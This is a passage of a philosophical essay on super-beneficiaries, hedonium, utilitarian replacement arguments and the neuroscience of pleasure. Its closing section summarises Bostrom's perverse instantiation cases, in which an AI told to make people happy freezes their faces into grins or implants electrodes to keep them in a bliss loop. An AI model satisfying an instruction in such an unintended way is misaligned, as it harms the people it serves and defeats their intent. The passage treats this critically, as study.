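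Making the monster's life longer doesn't help much. Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or instant death, which suggests that the second fifty years add less than the first. Suffering seems to have no such limit, so he imagines a monster that lives for an immensely long time, can't die and is in agony at every moment. He supposes that we find a pile of unowned resources, and that whatever would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Chappell finds it very plausible that we should give the monster the whole pile, even though one creature's interests then outweigh everyone else's.

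He also considers a harder case, in which the resources are ours, we will die without them, and humanity has only a few years left anyway. He grants that sacrificing ourselves is much less obviously right in this case, but finds it defensible, since favouring ourselves because we had the resources first may be mere status quo bias.

Some people would still rather spread help widely. Suppose the monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. We have ten units of aid, and each unit relieves 2 points of suffering for the monster or 1 for anyone else. If the monster gets all ten, everyone ends up at −200. If all ten recipients get one unit each, the monster ends up at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell thinks the equal split is unfair to the one with the greatest need, though he admits he could be wrong.

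His reversal is good evidence that people don't object simply to one being outweighing many, but it is less successful as a defence of classical utilitarianism. One of his explanations for our different reactions to the two monsters is that benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Classical utilitarians deny this, so if it is true, Nozick's happy monster still counts against them. Chappell suggests they can treat priority for the worse off as a useful rule of thumb, since resources usually do more good for the badly off. He also notes that under prioritarianism, if one being is far worse off than everyone else, the slightest relief for it might justify great harm to the others.

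A blissful super-beneficiary could resemble Nozick's monster if it already has a galaxy's resources and wants more, or be more like Chappell's if its owner is about to delete it to save electricity.

### Taking, killing and declining to create

The image of the monster's maw combines acts that we should judge separately. We could divert resources to super-beneficiaries who already exist. We could kill people and create super-beneficiaries in their place. Or we could decline to create any. Person-affecting views, which count only effects on those who exist or will exist anyway, treat these very differently:

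| View | Diverting resources | Killing and replacing | Declining to create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Required if they gain more than we lose | Required if it yields the greatest total | Wrong if creating them would yield the greatest total |
| Rights-based views | Wrong to seize what people own, but public funds are open to dispute | Wrong without consent | Permissible |
| Prioritarianism | Depends on who is worse off as well as who gains more | Usually an improvement, if new lives count | Usually a loss, if new lives count |
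| Strict person-affecting views | They count fully once they exist | Wrong if only newcomers gain | Permissible, and required if creating them would harm us |

Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. Rights-based views usually forbid taking other people's belongings and treat giving away your own as generous rather than obligatory. But these rights don't settle how a state should share its budget. Suppose AI puts people out of work and a government pays everyone a basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead aims to benefit everyone equally, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

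Governments could limit how fast digital minds reproduce. In a thought experiment by Shulman and Bostrom, people can have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. We would probably limit human reproduction too in that case, so a limit on digital minds needn't be discriminatory. Giving humans priority because they are human is harder to defend, since people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Favouring those closest to us may not put humans first, because an AI assistant could be closer to us than a stranger on the other side of the world.

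Prioritarianism gives humans some protection against losing resources to super-beneficiaries. If each person's contribution to the good is the square root of her well-being, raising a human from 1 to 4 adds as much good as raising a super-beneficiary from 100 to 121. Humans have much less protection against being replaced, because a new super-beneficiary at 100 contributes 10, while a human at 1 contributes only 1.

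Many people who value new happy lives would consider it a catastrophe if we never created super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues instead that we have reason not to create them, because once they existed, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources. Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people, expresses a person-affecting view that supports Agar.

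This defence has a drawback. Suppose we can either exploit the environment, which gives present people a welfare level of 110 and future people 50, or conserve it, which gives both 100. Our choice also affects who is born, so the future people at 50 would never have existed if we had conserved the environment. On a strict person-affecting view, we therefore can't object to exploitation on their behalf. For the same reason, such a view may not protect future humans from super-beneficiaries that we create now.

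Weaker views give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. On other views, we must avoid creating miserable lives but needn't create happy ones. Some of these views also require the future to be good on balance, so we might have to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset any misery we can't prevent.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson rejects the distinction behind these views. He argues that someone who never exists is worse off than she would be with a good life. Bykvist and a co-author reply in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* that the argument is invalid as Persson states it, and that its premises remain doubtful even when the argument is repaired.

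Killing people to make room for others is a much older problem for utilitarians. Knutsson quotes Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that it had already led many philosophers to reject total utilitarianism. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, suggests counting the interruption of someone's plans and projects as a further harm of death. If her remaining years are worth 50 units and the interruption counts as a loss of another 50, killing her would be justified only if her replacement's life were worth more than 100. That rules out killing her for a slightly happier substitute, but not for one with a thousand times her well-being.

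Adding other values to the theory may not rule out replacement. Knutsson describes a view on which beauty matters as well as well-being, and we must also be courageous. On this view, if the killer had enough courage, it might still be acceptable to kill us and replace us with a happier and more beautiful world.

Person-affecting views rule out killing someone for the sake of a being that doesn't exist yet. But if a super-beneficiary already exists and would gain more from that person's resources than the person would lose by dying, a person-affecting utilitarian could object to the killing only by appealing to something like a right to life.

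Replacement needn't involve killing. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that we should give way to wiser and happier successors, and he pictures a night sky in which each light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind. If people lived out their lives and had digital successors instead of children, nobody would be killed or robbed, so anyone who still objected would have to explain what would be lost.

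### A priority for the worse-off group

In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong proposes an answer that counts only well-being. He imagines that the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being. Replacing her with them raises both total and average well-being. Ordinary prioritarians would also count this as an improvement. On the square-root rule, one human at 1 contributes 1, while ten super-beneficiaries at 100 contribute 10 each, or 100 in total. If every such replacement makes the world better, the best world contains no humans.

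Hong applies the prioritarian idea to groups instead of individuals. If $W_s$ is the total well-being of super-beneficiaries and $W_h$ is that of humans, the value of the world is

$$O = g(W_s) + g(W_h),$$

where $g$ is a curve that rises ever more slowly. The better off the super-beneficiaries are as a group, the less their further gains matter. Eventually, keeping one more human does more good than adding ten more of them.

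Suppose there are enough resources for 10,000 humans with one unit of well-being each, or for super-beneficiaries with 1,000 times as much in total. If $g$ is a square root, the best arrangement keeps about ten humans and has a value of

$$\sqrt{9{,}990{,}000} + \sqrt{10} \approx 3{,}163.9.$$

Replacing those ten as well lowers the value to $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}$, or about 3,162.3. Humans should therefore get roughly 0.1 per cent of the resources. If $g$ is a logarithm, they should get half.

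This blocks complete replacement, but only narrowly. Giving the super-beneficiaries the last humans' resources would raise their well-being by 0.1 per cent. If our extinction also benefited them in some other way, bringing the increase to slightly more than 0.2 per cent, extinction would count as better under the square-root rule. With a logarithm, no benefit to them could be enough, because the logarithm falls without limit as a group's well-being approaches zero. The choice of curve therefore determines whether humanity gets a tiny share or half of everything, and whether its extinction is a small loss or an infinite one. Hong doesn't claim to know which curve is right.

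His formula also counts creating new groups as an improvement. Splitting one group with 1,000 units into two with 500 each raises the value from about 31.6 to 44.7, so by this measure a ruler could improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To prevent this, Hong says that worlds with different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better nor are they equally good. He accepts the unwelcome result that creating an oppressed group doesn't make the world worse either.

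This principle gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries. Once they exist, both groups have existed whatever we do next, so we can say that letting humanity die out would be worse than keeping it. But according to Hong's footnotes, a world with only humans remains incomparable with one in which super-beneficiaries appear and replace us. The theory therefore gives no guidance to someone choosing between leaving things alone and creating beings that would certainly wipe us out, which is the choice that people worried about replacement most want to get right.

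The theory's conclusions also depend on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary utilitarianism, or something close to it, if everyone belongs to the same group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a group of one. Hong suggests that groups matter when they help explain large differences in well-being, but he doesn't offer a full theory. He thinks we have to decide partly by asking which distributions seem right. That may be reasonable, but it means that someone who feels no need to keep humanity going can decline to treat humans as a separate group.

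Hong discusses two stranger results. The first is that it may matter how well off your ancestors were. If an Egyptian and a non-Egyptian are equally well off now, but ancient Egypt had a golden age, the theory might imply that we should give a chocolate bar to the non-Egyptian. Hong welcomes this sensitivity to history because it can explain why we owe reparations to a group that has since caught up.

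The second is more serious. If a few wonderfully happy royals live alongside a vast number of poor people whose lives are barely worth living, the poor may have more total well-being because of their numbers and so count as the better-off group. It could then be better to create one more royal with a mediocre life than to double every poor person's well-being. Hong says we could measure a group's well-being in some other way, or accept the result. He points out that humans are like the royals compared with insects, so under a theory that always favoured the masses, we might have to give everything to insects. This is a good reason to limit the weight given to large numbers, but it does little to justify creating the mediocre royal instead of helping the poor.

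### Containers for pleasure

People who object to replacement often say that utilitarianism treats us as containers. *Value Receptacles* quotes Peter Singer's description of the total view: "It is as if sentient beings are receptacles of something valuable". On this view, breaking a receptacle doesn't matter if its contents can go into another without spilling. John Rawls made the related complaint that utilitarians don't take the distinction between persons seriously.

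Chappell separates two versions of the objection. The first is that utilitarians care about pleasure and not about the people who feel it. He agrees that this would be perverse, but says utilitarians can hold that pleasure is good *because it is good for someone*. If a utilitarian of this kind somehow came to believe that Bob's pain was good for Bob, she would lose her reason to relieve it, while someone who simply wanted less pain in the world would still have a reason.

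The second version is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable, as Connie did when she felt indifferent about whom to save. Chappell replies that utilitarians can value each person separately, and that this affects what they should regret. You have nothing to regret if you spend $5 to make $10, but if you harm one person to help another more, you should regret it for the harmed person's sake, even if you acted rightly. He contrasts this with choosing which foot to have massaged, where indifference makes sense because either massage adds to the same person's comfort.

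*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks the utilitarian in this second objection is a straw man. He argues that because total well-being consists of individuals' well-being, nobody could value the total for its own sake and its parts only as a means. The massage example suggests otherwise, since we can care about our comfort without caring separately about each foot.

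Chappell also turns the complaint against his critics, arguing in *Separate people have independent value* that we fully respect people as separate only if we hold that torturing five of them to death is five times worse than torturing one. But a critic can accept that each death is a separate loss and still deny that we may inflict one to prevent the others. Chappell shows that a utilitarian can have decent feelings about the people she sacrifices, but her regret would be little comfort to them.

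His reply also fits the case for hedonium badly. Rawlette, for example, locates the goodness of pleasure in the feeling itself, which is closer to the view Chappell calls perverse than to the one he recommends. Hedonium also doesn't exist yet, so we can't create it for its own sake. Chappell admits that we may have to want merely possible people to exist "for the sake of the world", but he thinks we can still care separately about each possible life, such as Bill's possible child and Max's. That is hard to do with a trillion identical specks of bliss, which look much more like the two massages.

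### Would you still be there?

Becoming one of the happier beings yourself might avoid these conflicts, but it would benefit you only if you survived the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the common assumption that you are justified in having special concern for a future person only if that person will be you.

If someone converted your matter into hedonium, Pearce writes, "intuitively the intense undifferentiated bliss wouldn't be me". By contrast, even radically raising your hedonic set point seems to preserve most of your memories, values and preferences.

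He is probably right about hedonium. It has no memories, plans or character to connect it to anyone, and converting a person into it would take her brain apart. Her atoms would survive, but they would also survive if she died and a tree grew from her remains. The conversion is therefore another case of killing and replacing her. Her consent might answer an objection based on rights, but she still wouldn't be the one experiencing the bliss.

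Pearce's own proposal is harder to judge. Suppose a woman's mood rises a little each year until it reaches +70, far above the human range, and each year's change preserves 95 per cent of what connects her to her earlier self. After 50 years, about 8 per cent remains. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a philosophy dissertation, treats this connection as a matter of degree and examines how it limits how much we should care about our later selves. Ordinary ageing weakens it too. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the child she was at five, but the child still had reason to want her to be happy.

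Parfit distinguished two views of personal identity. On the intuitive view, whether a future person is you is a further fact beyond their physical and psychological connections to you, while on the reductive view there are only those connections. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir argues that the usual reason for wanting to become a radically enhanced, nonbiological "posthuman" makes sense only on the intuitive view. On the reductive view, once we know how the posthuman is connected to you, there may be no deeper fact about whether you will be the one enjoying its life.

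Pearce goes further. He has called one collection of his writings *The Myth of Enduring Metaphysical Egos*, and Qualia Computing's *Ontological Qualia* (2015) lists him with Hume and Parfit as a believer in "empty individualism", the view that each of us exists only for a moment. If he is right, turning someone into hedonium doesn't end a self that would otherwise have lasted until tomorrow, but nobody lasts long enough to benefit from a higher set point either. Pearce can still say that future moments of happiness are better than future moments of misery, whoever has them, but he can't take literally his story in which you wake up tomorrow in an extremely good mood.

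## Can such states be made, and could we tell?

Nobody has yet made any creature superhumanly happy, or even kept one happy for life. People who hope to do so often start from experiments in which animals worked tirelessly to stimulate their own brains, but those experiments are probably better evidence of craving than of bliss.

### The rat and the lever

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds soon called these areas pleasure centres, and reported that a hungry rat often ignored food to go on stimulating itself. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to reach a lever that delivers the current, and that some press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse. In one unpublished story, macaques refused to let go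 of the device that triggered the current, and a mechanic had to pull it away with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

People often add that the rats will starve to death at the lever. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received current continuously for up to six weeks. Their weight fell at first, stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The paper presents this as a refutation of the starvation story, but these rats got the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between it and food.

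People and animals can work hard for something without enjoying it, so researchers measure enjoyment separately by watching faces. Newborn babies lick their lips at sugar and grimace at bitter tastes, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a 1991 experiment in which Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this measure on rats with electrodes at a classic self-stimulation site. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they didn't lick their lips any more than before. If anything, they gaped at sugar as though it were bitter.

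So the current made the rats want food more without making it taste better. It might still have produced a pleasure unrelated to food. Unlike rats, a few people with electrodes in their brains could say whether they felt such a pleasure.

### Robert Heath's patients

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in patients with schizophrenia, depression and other conditions. In a 1963 experiment, they put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. They varied which electrode the lever and the button each controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

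Other patients carried a box that let them stimulate themselves whenever they liked. One man, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for his septal area, deep in the front of the brain. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm he could never reach, and that he sometimes pressed frantically to try to get there. Another patient, a young man whose homosexuality Heath was trying to change, pressed up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath described him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria.

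Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that most "pleasure electrodes" caused pleasure. The first man's account supports them, since he seems to have been seeking a pleasure that never came. The second man's case is harder to interpret, because the description of euphoria is Heath's, and Heath wanted the treatment to work. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* accepts that Heath's patients felt pleasure, but adds that the treatment did little for their schizophrenia.

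Some electrodes do seem to make people happy. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports on two people who received electrical stimulation in the amygdala. One laughed, described beautiful green pastures and said he "could do this all day". The other reported some euphoria and said he felt "practically normal", the happiest he had been since the session began. These reports are good evidence of pleasure, though of a degree well within the human range.

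### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach explain these results by separating two processes that usually occur together. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on an animal. "Liking" is a reaction of the brain and body, such as licking the lips, to something pleasant. They put both words in quotation marks because either process can occur without conscious feeling.

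Dopamine mainly drives wanting. Losing about 99 per cent of it in the relevant pathways doesn't reduce rats' liking reactions to sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, who also have too little dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Some patients who take high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, but they don't typically report intense pleasure.

Liking depends on much smaller areas, which Berridge and Kringelbach call hedonic hotspots. In rats, researchers have found hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the forebrain, and in part of the brainstem. The cortex may contain two more. Each hotspot they have measured is about one cubic millimetre.

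To find the first hotspot, researchers injected rats with a morphine-like drug at different points in one part of the nucleus accumbens. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the drug tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar, but only in one quadrant. Farther back, it reduced them. Yet the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever they received the injection. An experimenter who measured only how much they ate would have thought the whole area produced pleasure.

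If hotspots grow in proportion to the brain, a human hotspot would measure about a cubic centimetre. Five would take up roughly 0.4 per cent of the brain, which seems encouraging for anyone who hopes to make hedonium from pleasure circuitry alone. Some children born with almost no cortex smile, giggle and enjoy music, so a large part of the brain may be unnecessary for pleasure.

But a hotspot doesn't seem to work alone. If researchers block the natural opioids in either of the two forebrain hotspots, stimulating the other no longer increases liking. In these experiments the hotspots also amplify the reaction to something else, such as the taste of sugar, and nobody has shown that a hotspot would feel anything outside a brain. A threefold increase in lip-licking also doesn't show that pleasure has tripled.

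Liking may not require feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Happy faces made them pour and drink more of a fruit drink and willing to pay more for it, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither changed how people rated their mood. If people can have such reactions without feeling them, an engineer could copy the circuit for liking perfectly and still produce no pleasure.

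### People who feel little pain

Some people's genes already spare them part of the suffering that Pearce wants to abolish. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) described a Scottish woman, since identified as Jo Cameron, who needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation in her sixties. She had the lowest possible scores on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She was also forgetful, and often noticed her burns only by their smell.

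The enzyme FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron is missing a small stretch of DNA near the gene for FAAH, in a region now called FAAH-OUT, and she has unusually high levels of anandamide. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) investigates how the missing stretch reduces FAAH. It also reports that more than a thousand other genes were unusually active or inactive in her skin cells, so it is hard to tell which changes a designer would need to copy.

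Cameron is one person, and she also has a common variant of the FAAH gene itself. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reports that, among about 900 women who had surgery for breast cancer, the 72 with two copies of this variant were less sensitive to cold pain than the others. But nearly half of the women had at least one copy, so the variant alone doesn't make people like Cameron. Blocking the FAAH enzyme with drugs has also been disappointing. In a 2012 trial, a Pfizer drug that shut down almost all FAAH activity didn't relieve pain in people with arthritic knees.

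Mutations in another gene, SCN9A, show how dangerous it can be to feel no pain at all. Pain nerves need the protein this gene produces. In 2006 a team led by James Cox and Geoffrey Woods described six children from three related families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. The team had first heard of a boy who earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on hot coals, but he died shortly before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

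These mutations remove a warning without replacing it, whereas Pearce wants smaller pleasures to serve as the warning. Cameron is closer to what he has in mind, since she has worked, raised children and reached old age in good spirits. But having little pain or anxiety is very different from always being happier than anyone alive today is at their best.

In 2015 Meike Bartels combined studies of nearly 56,000 people and estimated that genetic differences account for about 36 per cent of the variation in well-being. The estimate supports Pearce's claim that choosing among embryos could make children somewhat happier on average. It isn't evidence that +70 is possible, because heritability describes differences within the range of well-being people already have.

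### Bliss through concentration

Some experienced meditators say they can enter states of intense joy at will. Buddhists call a series of these states the jhanas and reach them by concentrating on one thing until everything else fades from attention. In 2013 Michael Hagerty and colleagues scanned one such meditator, who reported great joy, and found increased activity in the nucleus accumbens. In 2023 Matthew Sacchet's group published a study of another meditator, whom they scanned 27 times as he moved through the jhanas.

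If these reports are accurate, a healthy brain can produce strong pleasure without drugs, electrodes or any outside reward. That would be important for Pearce's project, but each of the two studies had only one participant, and activity in the nucleus accumbens could reflect wanting as well as liking. The states are also temporary, and people enter them by withdrawing from ordinary life, whereas Pearce wants people to feel at least as good while they argue, raise children and repair the roof.

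### Would a bare reward circuit feel anything?

Hedonium would probably have to do without most of what these people and animals have in common, including a body. Whether a computer running only a simulated reward circuit could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true:

| Theory | What consciousness requires | A bare reward circuit on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information that many different systems in the mind can use at once | Probably unconscious, since it has few other systems to inform |
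| Higher-order | A mind that represents its own states | Unconscious unless part of it represents the pleasure |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between stages of processing | Possibly conscious |
| Integrated information | Physical parts that affect one another as a unified whole | Unconscious, though the same circuit on special hardware might not be |

Under the first two theories, a designer would have to keep some of the faculties that Bostrom's AI discards. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, so no program could make an ordinary computer conscious to any significant degree.

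Experiments haven't settled which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of the global workspace and integrated information theories on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of each theory had agreed on in advance. Some of each theory's predictions failed. These theories also mostly concern whether a system has experiences, not whether it enjoys them, so someone trying to build hedonium could succeed in making a conscious system but find that its experiences were neutral, or that it suffered and was dolorium instead.

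### Pearce and the problem of binding

Pearce denies that ordinary computers can support a unified mind, and his argument starts from physics. He told Raal that experience is what the physical world is made of, so even a single neuron may have a tiny flash of it. This raises the question of why the brain's 86 billion neurons form one mind rather than 86 billion separate specks of experience. The 330 million people of the United States communicate constantly without forming a national mind, and the 500 million neurons in the gut don't seem to form a person.

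A mind can do much more when its specks of experience are joined together, which Pearce calls phenomenal binding. Some people with brain damage can see only one object at a time. Others can't see motion, so a lion would appear in one place and then another without seeming to approach. Pearce believes binding depends on quantum superposition, in which a system is in several states at once. Ordinary computers work only because their parts don't stay in superpositions, so he thinks they can't have minds.

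Most people who study consciousness would reject at least one step of this argument. Pearce himself grants that the brain seems too warm and wet for superpositions to last long enough to matter, and that his view of the physical world is only a conjecture. The lack of a classical explanation of binding also doesn't show that such an explanation is impossible.

Even if he is right about binding, hedonium may not need it. On his view the parts of a computer already have some kind of experience, so a machine might contain countless tiny pleasures with no single subject who feels them all. A hedonist who cares only about total pleasure could accept that. The harder problem would be finding out whether these tiny experiences were pleasant.

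### A program that says it is happy

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He imagines a very simple attempt at hedonium, a program that sets a number called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the program's message would mean that it had ultimate suffering, even though nothing in the machine had changed. The label therefore can't be what makes the program happy.

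Armstrong's solution is to require that a program have enough structure and interaction with the world for us to work out what its states mean even if someone scrambled all the labels. If the blissful state includes a happy memory, the program must store and retrieve memories, not just contain a file called "happy memory". If the state includes expecting more happiness, the program must be capable of surprise. That is a problem for identical copies of one moment, because the expectation is either right in every copy or wrong in every copy.

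Armstrong thinks that meeting these requirements will produce something like a population of varied agents who explore, learn and happen to be extremely happy. He says he probably wouldn't object to that, but doubts that "hedonium" is the best name for it.

One reader replied that we could fill the universe with wireheaded humans, or just their brains, and get plenty of real pleasure with very little else. It would be surprising, the reader argued, if the same process required rich and worthwhile lives once it was moved to a computer. Another reader suggested that Armstrong had explained what it takes for a mind to mean something, which may not be what it takes to feel something. An animal, for example, might be just as happy as a human without any concept of happiness.

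The second reply seems right if pleasure is a felt quality, since a toothache hurts whether or not we label it correctly. Armstrong's argument has more force if pleasure depends on an attitude, as Heathwood believes, because a desire is always for something, and a designer would have to explain what makes a circuit's state a desire for its own sensation. On either view, Armstrong is right that naming a variable "happiness" is no evidence that a system is happy.

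### Why a reward signal is not pleasure

In reinforcement learning, a reward is only a number that guides how the program changes. Adding a constant to every reward can turn negative rewards positive without changing the best behaviour, so the sign of a reward needn't indicate pleasure or pain. The comparison with brains gives little more reason to link reward with pleasure. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a similar teaching signal, though Berridge and Kringelbach question this. Even if it does, dopamine seems able to rise without making anything more pleasant.

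In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini look beyond reward signals to language agents. These agents combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town of such agents, one with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, agents like this really want things.

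Pleasure is less certain. If it is a distinctive feeling, or a dimension of experience like loudness, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents probably have none. The prospects are better if pleasure is an attitude. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for example, holds that pleasure represents a net increase in how well one's desires are satisfied. A programmer could add something like this quite easily by making the agent assess, after each action, how far that action had advanced its goals.

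This seems too easy, because if such an assessment is pleasure whether or not anything feels it, someone could make hedonium by filling a galaxy with computer files recording that everything is going well. An attitude theorist can avoid this by requiring, as many would, that the attitude be towards a conscious sensation, but then we still have to ask whether the machine is conscious.

### What could count as evidence?

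Asking a machine how it feels isn't a good test of whether it feels anything. ELIZA was a simple program that turned people's statements into questions, yet in the 1970s some people confided in it and thought it emotionally sensitive. Berridge points out that a program can talk movingly about sunsets without enjoying them. A modern language model is trained on a huge number of human descriptions of feelings, so we would expect it to describe pleasure well whether or not it felt any.

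Better evidence might come from changing a human brain a little at a time. Suppose surgeons replaced one of a woman's hotspots with a chip, and she still said she enjoyed her food and showed the same involuntary signs of pleasure. That would be good evidence that the chip could do the hotspot's work in a whole brain. By repeating this with other parts, researchers could learn which are necessary for pleasure and whether silicon can replace them.

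Researchers could also borrow the test that Berridge and Kringelbach consider strongest for brain scans, in which the stimulus stays the same while its pleasantness changes. Chocolate tastes less good after you eat a lot of it, so brain activity that falls along with your enjoyment probably tracks pleasure and not just sweetness. If the same pattern appeared in people, in animals and in people with artificial parts, finding it in a machine would be some evidence that the machine feels pleasure. But we can identify the pattern only because people can tell us when the chocolate stops being pleasant.

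Pearce has suggested that a "reversible thalamic bridge" between two brains might one day let one person feel another's suffering directly. Someone might try to connect her brain to hedonium in the same way, to check whether it feels bliss. But any bliss she felt might be her own brain's response to the signal, just as an electrode can produce euphoria without feeling any.

All these methods become less useful as the mind becomes simpler. A mind without language can't describe its pleasure, one without a face can't show it by licking its lips, and one without desires can't choose to repeat the experience. A cautious builder would therefore want to know exactly what makes experience pleasant in creatures that can show it before building a mind without these abilities.

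## Should anyone adopt maximal pleasure as an aim?

Suppose someone learned exactly what makes an experience pleasant and was sure that only pleasure is good in itself. She might still bring about more pleasure by not aiming at it, just as people who try hard to fall asleep often lie awake. Knowing what is good doesn't settle what a person should pursue, let alone what goal she should give to a government or a machine.

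### The paradox of hedonism

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick describes a player who, before a game, wants the excitement of the contest but doesn't care about winning. He can't fully have that excitement unless he comes to want victory while he plays. Artists and scholars likewise enjoy their work most when they forget about enjoying it. Sidgwick called this the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism", the idea that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too strong.

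Sidgwick didn't think this made the pursuit of pleasure futile. He called it "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible hedonist will put pleasure out of her mind much of the time. He thought this was fairly easy, since people constantly become absorbed in the means and forget what they originally wanted. The one exception he admitted was the rare pleasure of renouncing oneself completely, which someone who ultimately seeks her own happiness can't have.

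The paradox of hedonism hardly affects hedonium, because hedonium doesn't pursue anything. Sidgwick also found the effect scarcely visible in passive sensual pleasures. It matters more for the active people in the future Pearce envisions, who will need to care about their friends and projects for their own sake.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, imagines a devoted husband, John, who explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this. But Railton thinks a hedonist needn't be like John. A husband can act for his wife's sake while knowing that the marriage makes him happy and that he would consider ending it if it no longer did. His devotion is conditional, as most people's commitments are.

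Utilitarians can say the same about everyone's happiness. Sidgwick wrote that the end by which we judge whether actions are right needn't be the end we consciously aim at. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) uses "indirect utilitarianism" for views that separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure.

Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that the problem goes deeper. He starts from a suggestion that Joseph Butler made in 1726, that pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things. If so, someone who desires only pleasure has nothing to satisfy. Caring about other people's pleasure doesn't solve this, because in a group whose members want only one another's pleasure, nobody has any other desire to get things started. Dietz builds an objection to axiological hedonism on this:

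1. Rational people don't desire, for its own sake, anything they believe isn't worth desiring for its own sake.
2. So rational people who believe that only pleasure is good will desire only pleasure.
3. People who desire only pleasure will get much less of it.
4. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who believed it would get much less of what it calls good.
5. So, other things equal, we should reject axiological hedonism.

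Step 4 is doubtful. If a demon threatened to torture everyone unless we gave up a true belief, we should try to give it up, but it would still be true. Step 3 is weaker if Butler was wrong about pleasure. Sidgwick observed that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell came to him without any previous desire. Dietz himself thinks that some sophisticated versions of hedonism escape the objection.

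Railton notes that a society, too, might end up less happy with happiness as its only goal than with a wider range of goals. A ministry that had to raise the average happiness score, for example, could do so by rewording the questionnaire or deporting unhappy people. Even a utilitarian would probably prefer officials who refuse to compromise on honest statistics and civil rights.

These considerations restrain a powerful AI much less than a person. A machine that feels nothing has no enjoyment to lose by thinking about pleasure all day. Its better foresight would also give it less reason to follow ordinary moral rules.

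### Telling a machine to make us happy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers what a very capable AI might do if we gave it a simple goal such as making us smile. It could paralyse our faces into permanent grins. If we told it not to interfere with our facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An article from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes his next case, in which an AI told to "make us happy" puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and keeps us on a permanent "bliss loop".

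Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the instruction in a way nobody intended. The grins are a failure on any theory of value. If the electrodes really produced bliss, a hedonist might complain only that using whole human bodies to produce it was wasteful. But she should still worry that they might not. The electrodes that rats and patients worked hardest to switch on often seem to have caused more craving than pleasure, so an AI that judged our happiness by how eagerly we sought the current could leave us permanently craving it without ever enjoying it.

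Writing a better instruction is difficult. Bostrom notes that programming languages have no basic term for happiness. Defining it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only adds more terms to define, and the definition must eventually be written in terms of arithmetic and the contents of computer memory. Engineers can avoid writing a definition by training a system on examples, but all our clear examples of pleasure come from living creatures. The system might recognise that a child is happy and still misjudge whether a bare reward circuit feels pleasure.

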